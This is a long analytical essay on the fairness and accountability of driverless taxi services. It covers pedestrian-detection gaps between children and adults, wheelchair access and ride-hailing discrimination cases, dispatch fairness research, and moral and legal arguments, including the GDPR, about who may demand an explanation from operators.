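Tracking gives the car several chances to detect the same person. If each new image were an independent chance, a detector with the average miss rates for adults and children would miss an adult in all five of five successive images less than 0.1% of the time, and a child about 1.6% of the time. Both risks are far lower than with a single image, but the child's is now roughly 20 times the adult's, up from less than double.

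Real images are not independent, since a child who is hard to see in one is likely to be hard to see in the next. The true figures would be higher and the ratio probably smaller. But the example shows that tracking can reduce everyone's risk without making it more equal. Liu and colleagues also tested three tracking methods and found little difference between them, because the results depended mainly on how well the detector worked.

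The tests may also make detection look too easy, because Li and colleagues left out small or heavily obscured people, who make up many of the hardest cases. A miss rate gives the same weight to missing a child on a distant pavement as to missing one in front of the bumper. It also measures only whether a system detects people, so it would not count the error if the taxi detected a wheelchair user but wrongly expected them to wait.

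A test of the complete system, with its own sensors and software, on people like the woman would answer her question. The developer is in the best position to run one.

### A good average and the remaining risk

Operators can reply that their vehicles should be judged by how often they hurt people. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's researchers reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. A reduction that large is a strong reason to want such vehicles on the road.

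An average fall in pedestrian injuries does not show who benefits. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over some distance, one of them a wheelchair user, and a driverless fleet injures eight. If three of the eight use wheelchairs, the risk to wheelchair users has tripled even though the average risk has fallen by 92%. Nothing suggests that this has happened with any real fleet, and with numbers this small, chance alone could produce the pattern.

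A detector can miss fewer pedestrians overall while its remaining misses fall more heavily on children. PRNet, the least reliable of the eight detectors in Li and colleagues' study, missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children. Faster R-CNN is much safer for a child than PRNet, but it is five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, compared with 1.4 times for PRNet.

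A parent should still prefer Faster R-CNN, so an unequal ratio does not by itself justify rejecting a system, though it does justify asking the developer what it is doing about the children who remain undetected. An operator could begin to answer by publishing injuries and near misses for each group, along with how often its cars encountered people in that group. It would have to include near misses because crash figures, however they are broken down, leave out the woman at the crossing.

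## Are some passengers served worse than others?

The woman at the crossing may also want to ride in the taxi. The service could have no vehicle that can carry her wheelchair, refuse her booking, not cover her district, make her wait longer than others or charge her more. Driverless services are new, so much of the evidence comes from Uber and Lyft, ride-hailing companies whose human drivers supply the cars.

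Poor service can come from design choices about what a vehicle or its software can do, such as whether a wheelchair fits through the door. It can also come from business choices about how the company runs the service, such as which districts it covers. A third cause is a learned pattern, which software picks up from data without anyone deciding on it, such as sending few cars to places that produced few bookings in the past.

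A company can account for a choice by giving its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. When a system has learned a pattern from data, there may be no such reasons to give, so the company has to measure what service different passengers get and say what it will do about the result.

### Is there a vehicle the passenger can use?

Nevada's transport regulator approved three driverless taxi services for the Las Vegas area on August 20, 2026. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first year, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each (Nevada Department of Business and Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). On August 26, Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York who was planning a visit, petitioned the regulator to reconsider Waymo's approval. Her power wheelchair weighs 388 pounds and does not fold, and she cannot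 ride in an ordinary car (Girnus, *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*, 2026).

Brickl wants the regulator to halt the rollout until Waymo shows how it will serve people like her. She argues that Waymo is breaking state law because it has not arranged an alternative for them. The transport news site Streetsblog reported that Waymo had no contract in Nevada with a company that could carry them.

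Nevada law does not require driverless taxi companies to provide accessible vehicles on request, although Streetsblog describes it that way. Under section 706B.180 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a company must have a policy against discrimination and must let passengers indicate that they need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. If it cannot supply one, it must direct them to an accessible alternative, "if available". A company could apparently comply by telling Brickl that nothing was available. The rule also does not require the alternative to arrive as quickly or cost the same. One private company quoted Brickl's hotel $373 each way for a ride between the airport and the Las Vegas Strip.

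Waymo replied that it would comply with Nevada's accessibility requirements and was assessing how to go beyond them, but it did not tell Girnus its plan. The regulator said, without elaborating, that it checks this before issuing a final permit. It also said that outsiders could challenge the approval only in court, but Streetsblog reads state law as allowing a petition to the agency within 15 days.

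Brickl's petition did not prevent the launch. Waymo opened to riders on September 14 (Zoltek 2026, *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas*). Since the permit depended on meeting the accessibility requirements, the regulator's staff presumably accepted Waymo's arrangements, but that does not help Brickl find out who would carry her.

In July, a Waymo spokesperson explained the company's choice of vehicle to a council committee in Washington, DC, saying it had found no electric vehicle that was both fully wheelchair-accessible and suited to its technology. According to Streetsblog, electric cars carry bulky batteries in the floor, where they get in the way of a ramp. This reasonably explains the design constraint, but not why Waymo chose to open the service before finding a way around it.

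Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also uses a vehicle that cannot take wheelchairs, but it would find it harder to blame the car market because it designed the vehicle itself. The US Department of Transportation has approved several thousand of these vehicles for use nationwide, according to *Self-driving taxis are in Las Vegas. Now what?* (Boger, 2026). Tesla has said it is developing a wheelchair-accessible driverless vehicle but has given no date.

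The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board tried to get conditions set in advance. In its March 2026 letter, *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego*, the board urged the city to require that wheelchair-accessible vehicles make up at least 10% of Waymo's fleet at all hours, with waits "equitable" to those for other vehicles. It also asked for a disability hotline, yearly reports on complaints, regular audits and some means of enforcement. The city may have little power to impose these recommendations, because the state licenses driverless taxis in California.

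Making 10% of cars accessible would not by itself equalise waits. If available cars were scattered at random across the city, the nearest accessible one would be, on average, about three times as far away as the nearest car of any kind. This is because the average distance to the nearest car is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cars, and the square root of 10 is about 3.2. To equalise waits, Waymo would have to reserve accessible cars for the people who need them, or run more of them.

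### Whom do drivers refuse?

The US Justice Department accuses Uber and Lyft of violating the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bars private transport companies from discriminating against disabled people. It sued Uber in September 2025, seeking $125 million for riders who had complained. The department alleges that Uber and its drivers routinely refuse people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, and that Uber charges some of them cancellation fees after drivers turn them away. It filed a similar suit against Lyft on November 9, 2026, seeking $53 million (Justice Department, 2026).

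The Lyft complaint includes individual riders' accounts, which no court has yet tested. James Rath, who is legally blind, says a driver at an airport refused his guide dog and drove away without cancelling the ride. According to ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026), he alleges that Lyft followed up on his complaint only after he posted about it on social media, and then gave him a $10 credit. Law360's *DOJ Says Lyft Drivers 'Insult And Demean' Disabled Riders* reports that the lawsuit also alleges drivers twice refused David Tatel, a former federal appeals judge, because of his guide dog.

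Lyft disagrees with the allegations. It says it requires drivers to accept service animals and folding mobility devices, and can permanently remove drivers who refuse.

The Uber case has gone further but has not reached a verdict. On March 5, 2026, a judge refused to dismiss it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) rejected Uber's argument that it was a technology company and not a transport business. The order also held that the allegations of 17 riders were enough to suggest a pattern of discrimination, but left open whether Uber does discriminate. The case was continuing in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

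The same briefing compares how different groups of riders have fared in court. Blind riders, who were asking drivers to follow a rule the companies already had, have won early rulings and a nationwide settlement with Uber. People who cannot leave their wheelchairs need vehicles that few drivers own. The Congressional Research Service found three of their cases that had gone to trial, and the companies won all three. The courts held that the riders had not proposed a reasonable change that would produce a useful service. The ADA does not require any company to buy accessible vehicles.

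Even a settlement does not guarantee that drivers will comply. The National Federation of the Blind, an advocacy group, sued Uber in 2014 and reached a settlement in 2016 that included a period of monitoring. When the group asked for more monitoring, the court refused, finding that Uber had substantially complied and had reduced discriminatory incidents, "albeit only slightly". The federation's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million* reports that its members were protesting outside both companies' headquarters in October 2024.

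A driverless taxi has no driver to object to a guide dog, so it could solve a problem that has persisted despite years of policies and lawsuits. Brickl told Girnus that Waymo promotes its cars as great for blind people. That may well be true for many of them, although a blind passenger still has to find the car. The benefit is more mixed for someone with a folding wheelchair, because there is no driver to refuse the chair or to lift it into the boot. Brickl gains nothing, because her obstacle is the vehicle.

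Removing the driver also changes who is accountable. When a driver refuses a dog, the company can blame the driver, and the dispute is then about how well the company trained and disciplined its drivers. In one of the wheelchair cases, a court held that a shortage of willing drivers with accessible vehicles, rather than the company's policies, kept wheelchair users out. A company that chooses its own driverless fleet could hardly give that explanation. It could still point out that the ADA does not require it to buy accessible vehicles, so it may have a stronger duty to explain why wheelchair users can't get a ride than to provide one.

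### Where does the service run?

Waymo's first service area in Las Vegas covers 24 miles (presumably square miles) of the metropolitan area, according to Zoltek, and lies around the Strip, according to *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026). Anyone with a map of such an area and census figures can compare the income, race and age of the people who live inside and outside it. This could reveal inequitable coverage, though residents don't represent passengers well in a district full of hotels.

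A map cannot show how many people outside the boundary wanted a ride, whether the cars inside it cluster on a few profitable streets, or why the company drew the boundary there. The reason may be a design limit, if the company does not yet trust its software on certain roads, or a business choice, if it expects too little revenue from a district.

Sometimes someone other than the company decides whether it can serve a place. Nevada's approval includes the Las Vegas airport, but companies also need permission from the county's aviation department to serve it. A passenger stranded there might be asking the wrong party for an account. The state regulator must also approve any change to a company's service area, so it could ask for the reasons each time.

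A company might favour some districts because trips there bring in more money. In *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (2025), Dang, Lu and colleagues analysed the trips that ride-hailing companies reported to the city of Chicago between 2018 and 2023. They found that trips in the centre and at the airports brought in considerably more per hour than trips in outlying areas.

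The public records do not link trips to drivers, so Dang and colleagues reconstructed plausible working days by joining trips that were close in time and place. For a week in August 2023, they found a group of these reconstructed drivers on the city's South Side whose trips brought in as little as $12.74 an hour. That figure includes the platform's share, so actual pay would have been lower.

Human drivers have a reason to avoid areas where they earn less, and no single driver is responsible for the resulting gap in service. A company that runs driverless cars faces the same difference in revenue, but it decides where all its cars go. If it leaves a poorer district with few cars, either the company made that business choice or its software learned to do so from past bookings, and an outsider could not tell which.

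### Who waits longest?

Earlier research cited by Dang and colleagues found that African American passengers faced more cancellations and longer waits. Chicago's public records could not confirm this, because the city removes passengers' identities and the records lack detailed waiting times. Records of completed trips also leave out people who gave up on getting a ride.

Companies' own data can show more. Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *HCRide*, used more than a million ride-hailing orders from the Chinese city of Shenzhen to compare average waits across 491 areas. They found large differences between places, including between the business district and the suburbs, and between times of day in the same place. They then trained software to assign drivers to passengers, using a reward that penalises long waits and also penalises waits that stray from a benchmark for that area and hour:

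reward = −(1 − α) × wait − α × (average squared gap between waits and the benchmark)

People choose α, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much fairness counts. At 0, the software learns only to shorten waits, regardless of who benefits. Although the software learns the pattern of service, the people who choose α can be held accountable for the weight given to fairness. In tests on the Shenzhen data, the new method improved both efficiency (by 1.77%) and fairness between areas (by 5.29%) compared with existing methods.

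The benchmark is open to question. Jiang and colleagues allow longer waits where there are more passengers for each driver who likes to work there. If two areas have equal demand but one has half as many such drivers, a wait twice as long can count as fair there. That makes some sense when drivers choose where to work, but with a driverless fleet it would excuse the operator for a shortage the operator had created.

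Passengers can also lose time after the car picks them up. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues simulated fleets of driverless cars on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, with start and end points taken from real taxi trips. They compared several coordinators, the programs that route the cars and decide which one moves first when they compete for space.

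The basic measure is slowdown, a trip's actual time divided by the time it would take on empty roads. A five-minute delay doubles the time of a five-minute trip, for a slowdown of 2, but adds only 10% to a 50-minute one. But long trips pass through more places where traffic can delay them. Either short or long trips fared worse, depending on the city and the coordinator.

To compare taxi zones fairly, Hu and colleagues removed the effect of trip length. They sorted trips into ten groups by length and subtracted each group's average slowdown from the slowdown of every trip in it. They averaged these differences for each zone and used the standard deviation across zones to measure spatial inequity. A value of 1 means that a zone's slowdown typically differs from the average across zones by a trip's whole empty-road time, which is ten minutes for a trip that takes ten minutes on an empty road.

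The gaps between zones widened as more cars used the roads, and they were larger when trips were grouped by origin than by destination. Neighbouring zones tended to have similar outcomes. These coordinators follow fixed rules, so nobody chose which zones would be disadvantaged, and the software did not learn the pattern from data. It arose from sending cars along congested routes, and an operator would discover it only by measuring how service differs between zones.

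Hu and colleagues tested two ways of helping delayed cars. One gives them priority when cars compete for the same space. The other, which they designed, periodically picks the most delayed cars and reroutes them around recent congestion. The table compares both with an existing coordinator that does neither. In each cell, the percentage is the extra travel time compared with empty roads, and the second figure is the inequity between starting zones.

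| City | Existing coordinator | Priority for delayed cars | New routes for delayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 257%; 1.01 | 293%; 1.32 | 181%; 0.56 |
| Chicago | 1,463%; 4.54 | 1,622%; 5.05 | 1,436%; 4.16 |
| San Francisco | 310%; 1.23 | 341%; 1.28 | 303%; 1.20 |

Giving priority to delayed cars raised total travel time by 8% to 10% and widened the gaps between zones, probably because the cars stayed on the same congested routes. Rerouting cut total travel time by 21% in Manhattan and by just under 2% in the other two cities, and it also narrowed the gaps. However, it took more computing time in Manhattan and San Francisco.

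There was still a trade-off in Chicago, where another coordinator achieved a smaller gap between starting zones (3.83) but added more extra travel time (1,541%). In Manhattan, prioritizing the most delayed cars contributed little to the benefit of rerouting, since rerouting delayed cars at random gave almost the same results.

These figures come from a stress test, and real passengers should not expect them. The test used as many cars as the network had junctions and started them all at the same moment, which is why trips in Chicago took about 16 times as long as on empty roads. The study leaves out the wait for pickup. It also has no data on passengers' race or income, so it cannot show whether the slow zones are poor. But it does give operators a way to check for unequal delays without collecting personal data.

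### Who pays more?

The Chicago records list what passengers paid, but they provide only limited evidence about whether fares were unfair. Hourly prices were higher in the centre and at the airports, which does not suggest that outlying districts paid more. However, an average for a large region could hide differences between neighbourhoods, and the records cannot show whether the software would have quoted two people different prices for the same trip. Dang and colleagues suspect that matching rules or regional fare structures cause the gaps in earnings, but they could not inspect either.

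Evidence about fees is more direct. Uber charged passengers who took more than a few minutes to reach the car, and the Justice Department alleged that it did so even when it knew a disability had caused the delay. Uber settled in 2021, agreeing to waive the fee for disabled riders who certify that they need more time and to provide several million dollars to more than 65,000 users. The settlement does not prove discrimination, though a fee like this could discriminate indirectly. The fee came from a business rule that anyone at the company could have read, so Uber could have explained it without examining any machine-learning software.

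All of this evidence comes from services with human drivers. A driverless taxi could charge a waiting fee in the same way, and its software might be less likely than a driver to detect why someone was slow.

Nevada's statutes on driverless fares prohibit additional charges to passengers with disabilities, according to the Nevada Legislature (2026). The Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 706B.160* (2021) also required companies to disclose their rates and how they calculate a fare. This disclosure would expose a discriminatory surcharge written into a company's pricing rules. But if a company used software that had learned to set prices from past demand, a description of the method might not reveal that passengers in one district regularly paid more. Those passengers would need to see typical fares for similar trips across the city.

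## Who may reasonably demand an account?

A passenger who suspects that riders in her district pay more than others can ask the operator why. Whether the operator owes her an answer depends on her standing, or entitlement to demand one. Regulators seldom have to argue for their standing because the law gives them their powers, but pedestrians and people whose streets the service does not reach usually do.

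Omeiza and colleagues sort the people who may need explanations from a driverless vehicle into three classes. Class A consists of end users and the public: passengers, auxiliary drivers, pedestrians, pedestrians with reduced mobility, and other road users such as cyclists. Class B consists of developers and the technicians who maintain the vehicles. Class C consists of regulators, system auditors, accident investigators and insurers.

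These classes indicate who might want an explanation and how technical it should be, but not who is entitled to one. They also leave out someone who can never get a ride, because Omeiza and colleagues define a stakeholder as someone whose role involves interacting with the vehicle. Even their pedestrians are people who might signal to it with a gesture. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) gives a longer list that includes bystanders, traffic police and emergency crews, but it also leaves out people who can never get a ride.

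What Omeiza and colleagues propose for people in Class A also contains a tension. Passengers could request instant explanations, but only "authorised entities", presumably the people in Class C, could see the underlying data, such as the vehicle's digital picture of its surroundings and the risks of the plans it considered. A passenger could therefore be told that the car detected nobody on the crossing and have no way to check.

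A passenger's right to an explanation does not include a right to the evidence behind it, such as raw sensor data. This restriction is reasonable up to a point, since the data would mean little to most passengers and may show other people. But the passenger must rely on the operator's word unless someone with access examines the data for her.

### Grounds for a claim

Suppose three people want an explanation. The first is a passenger whom a taxi dropped at the wrong entrance to a hospital. The second is a woman in a wheelchair who had to stop because a taxi did not yield to her. The third is a man with a power wheelchair who has never been offered a ride because the operator owns no car that can carry him.

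All three can say that the outcome affected them, but so can a driver who lost four seconds behind the taxi. This ground for demanding an account therefore usually comes with a condition that the stakes be high. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, argue that such a condition is too simple if it considers each decision alone. A low-stakes decision may be part of a high-stakes pattern, in which case even that one decision may entitle someone to an explanation. One late taxi is a nuisance, but a year of late taxis to dialysis appointments is much worse. Munch and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test harder to apply. Whoever handles a single complaint may not be able to see the pattern.

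A narrower ground for demanding an account is being subject to a decision. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes decision subjects from the people who make decisions alongside an AI system. European law gives some people a right to an explanation on a similar basis, according to the summary in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The passenger is clearly a decision subject, because the car chose where to stop.

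If the planner predicted that the woman would wait, the system made a decision about her. If the system never detected her, it arguably made no decision about her, and she would lose her standing because the failure was so complete. The man has a similar problem, since the operator decided which cars to buy without considering him. To be useful here, the category has to include people whom the system or its operator should have taken into account.

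The passenger's contract gives her a good claim to an account. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) treats informed consent as an assurance of trust, which commits a business to explaining later what its algorithms did. That suits someone who accepted a company's terms before she could know how its cars would behave. But the woman at the crossing agreed to nothing, and the man may have accepted the app's terms without ever getting a ride. It would be strange if only the person who chose the risk could ask about it. A company also writes its own terms and could try to exclude this duty from them.

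The taxi's cameras probably recorded the woman, and the company's systems logged the passenger's trip. Being recorded is a good reason to let people ask what the company holds about them and who can see it. It is a weaker reason for the company to explain why the car failed to brake, and it gives the man no claim, because he appears in no recording. If being recorded were the only ground for demanding an account, an operator could escape its duty by deleting the footage.

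The remaining need is for information to contest an outcome or adapt to it. The passenger may want a refund, the woman has to decide whether to trust that crossing again, and the man needs to know whether to complain or make other plans. Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* raises a related moral concern about opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions. As Buijsman (2026) describes it in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, the concern is that these algorithms threaten people's ability to shape their lives around their own goals.

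This ground covers all three, but a need for information does not by itself determine who has to provide it. The woman might also need to know how long the traffic lights stay red, and the city should answer that. A person's claim against the operator seems strongest when the operator's conduct affected them in a way that matters, alone or as part of a pattern, and the operator has information they need to respond.

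### The right to explanation

Some philosophers go further and defend a moral right to explanation. A leading example, Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is supposed to have committed and so can neither obey the rules nor contest the charge.

Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to represent one's interests to the people who make the rules, plan one's conduct around those rules, and get mistakes or unfairness put right. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that an interest supports a right only if the interest is weighty, widespread and under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden the right imposes.

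The right applies to institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. An institution can be non-voluntary because people cannot avoid its power or can hardly do without what it distributes. Vredenburgh's examples include employers, lenders and welfare agencies, and a taxi fleet fits awkwardly among them. A passenger with a bus stop outside her door can take the bus, so the man's claim depends on whether he has another way to travel. The woman at the crossing has less choice, because she cannot use the road without meeting the taxis. Her claim is stronger than the customer's on this point, although it is a stretch to call the operator her superior in a hierarchy.

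Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations as well as evidence of wrongdoing. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that required a personality test and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces employment law. An applicant with the same score but no lawyer in the family would probably not have realised there was anything to complain about. Such applicants also need to know why the employer considers the test relevant, so that they can judge whether the reason is good.

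Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers should state the relevant rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, and say what people generally have to do to get a particular result. This does not require a trace of every calculation. In Australia, a welfare algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, and people with seasonal work then received debt notices for allegedly claiming too much. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their own notices without learning how the system had processed their particular case.

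From an equivalent explanation, the woman would learn when the taxis are supposed to yield to wheelchair users and why the operator thinks its rule is adequate, but she would still need to know whether the taxi had followed that rule. Advice on getting a better result could even be insulting if it amounted to telling her to wear something brighter. Fixing the taxis would reduce her need for self-advocacy, which Vredenburgh accepts is sometimes fairer than helping people get better at it.

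### What the public and decision subjects are owed

The man outside the service might have a stronger case if his argument did not require him to be a decision subject. Political philosophers use "public reason" for the idea that those who exercise power should justify it in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar defends a related requirement of publicity. Reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether someone is exercising power over them legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the community as a whole.

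Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. A government that used its power well but entirely in secret would still fail the test, because citizens could not hold it to any limits or tell whether it was treating them as equals. Lazar makes an exception for choices that properly belong to one person, such as those about some gifts and close relationships. A company that needs a public licence and runs thousands of cars on public roads cannot easily claim that exception for its choice of where to sell rides.

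On this view, any resident could ask why the service stops at a particular street, but the answer would be about the policy. Lazar's argument does not obviously entitle a resident to the recording of someone else's near miss. Vredenburgh's rule-based explanations are also less demanding than a full public justification, because the operator has to give its reasons but does not have to show that everyone should find them sufficient.

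Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers have "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, beyond any duty to explain. These duties concern both what decision-makers believe and how they act, and relying on opaque systems can violate them. If the operator had never asked how its software would treat wheelchair users, it would have failed the woman before the taxi reached the crossing. Explaining that failure to her clearly afterwards would not make up for it.

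### Arguments against such a right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider explanations of single bureaucratic decisions, explanations grounded in public reason, and explanations of whole systems of automated decision-making. In their view, a right to any of these is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to get the same benefit than some alternative. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in other areas.

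Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that an explanation should identify the factors without which the decision would have gone another way. It should also help people to check for fairness, keep control of their lives or foresee wider harm. Opaque systems may be unable to supply such explanations, especially if people want reasons, so Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

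Others hold that accuracy matters more than explanation. Buijsman cites Alex John London's argument that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and that patients would suffer if doctors preferred a less accurate system because it was easier to explain. Maya Krishnan adds that one can detect discrimination by looking at the distribution of outcomes, without explaining the model. Her point applies well to pedestrian detection, where an explanation of one near miss cannot reveal a pattern.

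Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not always lead to better decisions. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was 86% accurate, largely because they kept their own answers when the system's were different. In another, with 181 recruiters, those who used a system with 85% accuracy made worse choices than those whose system had 75%, apparently because they made less effort. These results matter when a person makes the final decision, but have little bearing on a taxi that brakes, or fails to brake, without human input.

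Buijsman's other argument, which applies better to the taxi, is that systems improve when people can contest mistakes and someone can find the cause. Some causes are obvious from the pattern of mistakes, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but subtler ones are harder to find without an explanation. Buijsman concedes that current techniques often fail to provide good explanations, and concludes that organisations should use opaque AI in a supporting role, so that a human can still explain the final decision. The operator of a driverless taxi can hardly follow that advice for decisions made at a crossing, but could follow it when deciding which districts to serve.

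Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, challenge Vredenburgh's reliance on the interest in self-advocacy. They argue that explanations that serve self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checks, and that meeting both demands makes decisions less accurate in open-ended settings, where decision-makers discover the right criteria as they go. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to detailed explanations, though legality, fairness or trust can justify them in particular cases. The objection seems weaker at a crossing, where the rule that cars must yield exists in advance, than in a search for a promising employee.

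Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, argue that individual rights in privacy law have placed too great a burden on ordinary people, and that a right to information about an algorithm may give only the illusion of a remedy. They would keep such rights but add other measures, including agencies that act for users. Vredenburgh shares their concern and wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, who could also notice patterns across many complaints.

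Some of the objections do not apply to Vredenburgh's version of the right. It covers opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms, so it does not single out automated decisions, and it requires general rules that even the operator of a complex system can usually state. A right that few people use may still be useful. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) points out that having to explain decisions forces companies to keep adequate records, which removes an incentive to remain ignorant.

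Critics make a good case against a general right to a detailed explanation of every automated decision, but their case for letting an operator ignore someone its car nearly hit is much weaker. Only the operator can find out what went wrong and whether it could happen to others, which would justify an answer even without a general right.

### When standing is less clear

Children are a hard case because detectors miss them more often than they miss adults, and children are less able to complain. A small child has the same claim to an account as an adult on the pavement, and a parent should be able to ask for it on the child's behalf. This is less simple for teenagers. A parent has good reason to ask why a taxi left a 15-year-old on a dark road, but that does not entitle the parent to a history of everywhere the teenager has been.

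A relative of an adult normally needs that person's consent to ask for an account. Kyle Behm's father helped him because he understood the law, and a daughter might help a mother who finds the app confusing. If the mother has dementia and cannot consent, someone with authority to act for her should be able to ask. The daughter's own worry is a reason to treat her kindly, but not to send her the trip record.

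Associations can ask questions that one person would have little hope of getting answered. Ride-hailing workers have taken two companies to court for data about their earnings, work assignments and suspensions, according to *A relationship and not a thing*. A group of wheelchair users could collect reports from across a city and ask the operator for its rates of refusals and near misses. The group should not have to name a victim to request these figures, though it would need a member's permission to see that member's file.

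A resident of an unserved area has no contract, no recording and perhaps no decision to contest. Johnson notes that customers and activist groups can punish a company with boycotts or bad publicity, but a boycott by people who cannot use the service is not much of a threat. Their best argument is Lazar's, and the operator or its regulator could answer it by publishing the reasons for the service boundary and what would have to change before the service expanded beyond it.

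The passenger who watched her taxi fail to yield to a woman is asking for an account partly on that woman's behalf and partly on her own, because she was in the car and may have to decide whether to use it again. The operator can tell the passenger what the car did and whether it has corrected the fault, but not who the woman was or whether she has complained. The passenger may be the only person who knows which taxi it was, so her report should be enough for the operator to save the recordings.

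People who ask in bad faith might want to stage a near miss for money, find out where a former partner went, or learn how to make taxis stop. Their motives are hard to judge from a question. Atakishiyev and colleagues consider "adversarial" questions, such as why a car is turning left when it is actually turning right. Using five traffic scenes, they tested a model that answers questions about images, and it handled ordinary questions but failed on adversarial ones. They point out that a passenger with poor sight might ask such a question innocently.

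Limiting what an answer contains is usually safer than guessing who deserves one. An operator can tell anyone that its cars are meant to yield at crossings. It should be much more careful with a recording, and would need a way to check that the person asking was present at the recorded event. Repeated or abusive requests may justify a refusal, but an angry tone alone does not.

### Other people in the recording

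A recording of the near miss could show the woman, the passenger, children on the pavement and the number plates of parked cars. Omeiza and colleagues warn that tracking a driverless vehicle can reveal a passenger's location, frequent routes and usual travel times. If the woman received the full trip record, she might learn where the passenger lived. Giving the passenger the footage would mean sharing a video of a disabled stranger who never agreed to be in it.

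Neither of them needs all of that. The woman could receive a written account of the few seconds around the event, without details of the trip. She might also see a short clip with other faces blurred, although a neighbour might still recognise someone by their wheelchair. If the footage is too revealing to share, a regulator or independent expert could watch it and tell her whether it supports the operator's account.

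This is the best justification for reserving some data for authorised people, as Omeiza and colleagues suggest. It does not justify silence, because an operator can say that its car failed to detect someone without sharing footage of the street.

The table sets out what each person could reasonably ask for on these arguments, whether or not the law currently requires an answer.

| Who is asking | What they can reasonably ask for | Main limit |
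|---|---|---|
| Passenger | A prompt explanation of their own trip or fare, and their trip record | No footage that identifies others |
| Auxiliary driver | The same, and why the system asked them to take over or failed to | The same |
| Passenger asking about someone outside | What the car did, whether the operator has fixed the fault, and that it saves the recordings | Nothing about the other person's identity |
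| Pedestrian, cyclist or other road user, including those with reduced mobility | Whether the car detected them, what it expected them to do, why it acted as it did and what will change | They must give a time and place, and the passenger's trip stays private |
| Person refused or never offered a ride | The rule or shortage responsible, and any alternative | An explanation does not guarantee a ride |
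| Resident of an unserved area | The reasons for the boundary and what would change it | A general answer, not a personal one |
| Child | The same as an adult in their position, through a parent if necessary | A teenager keeps some privacy from parents |
| Relative of an adult | Whatever that adult could ask for | Consent, or authority to act for them |
| Association or other representative | Figures by group and district, and a member's file | The member's permission for the file |
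| Regulator, auditor or accident investigator | Recordings, test results and design records | Their legal powers and the purpose of the inquiry |
| Insurer | Data relevant to a claim or to the risk it covers | No general access to trips |
| Developer or technician | The technical data needed to find and repair a fault | No personal details the repair does not require |
| Person who seems to be asking in bad faith | Information that would be safe to give anyone | No recordings, and no details that would help them cause harm |

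## Which legal rights to an account exist, and whom do they leave out?

A good moral claim to an account is of little use against an operator that refuses to answer. Some laws compel companies to explain automated decisions, but legislators were mostly thinking of loans, jobs and benefits. Someone refused a cheap phone contract in Austria can demand an explanation. The woman at the crossing could probably get a copy of the recording, if it still exists, but would struggle to make the operator explain it.

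### Four conditions in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a taxi service, the controller would usually be the operator.

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to tell people what it does with their data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. These notices normally come before any decision, so they can describe a system only in general terms. Article 15 is more useful once something has gone wrong, because it lets people ask at any time for a copy of their data, and the controller normally has a month to reply.

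All three articles also require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can generally ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result.

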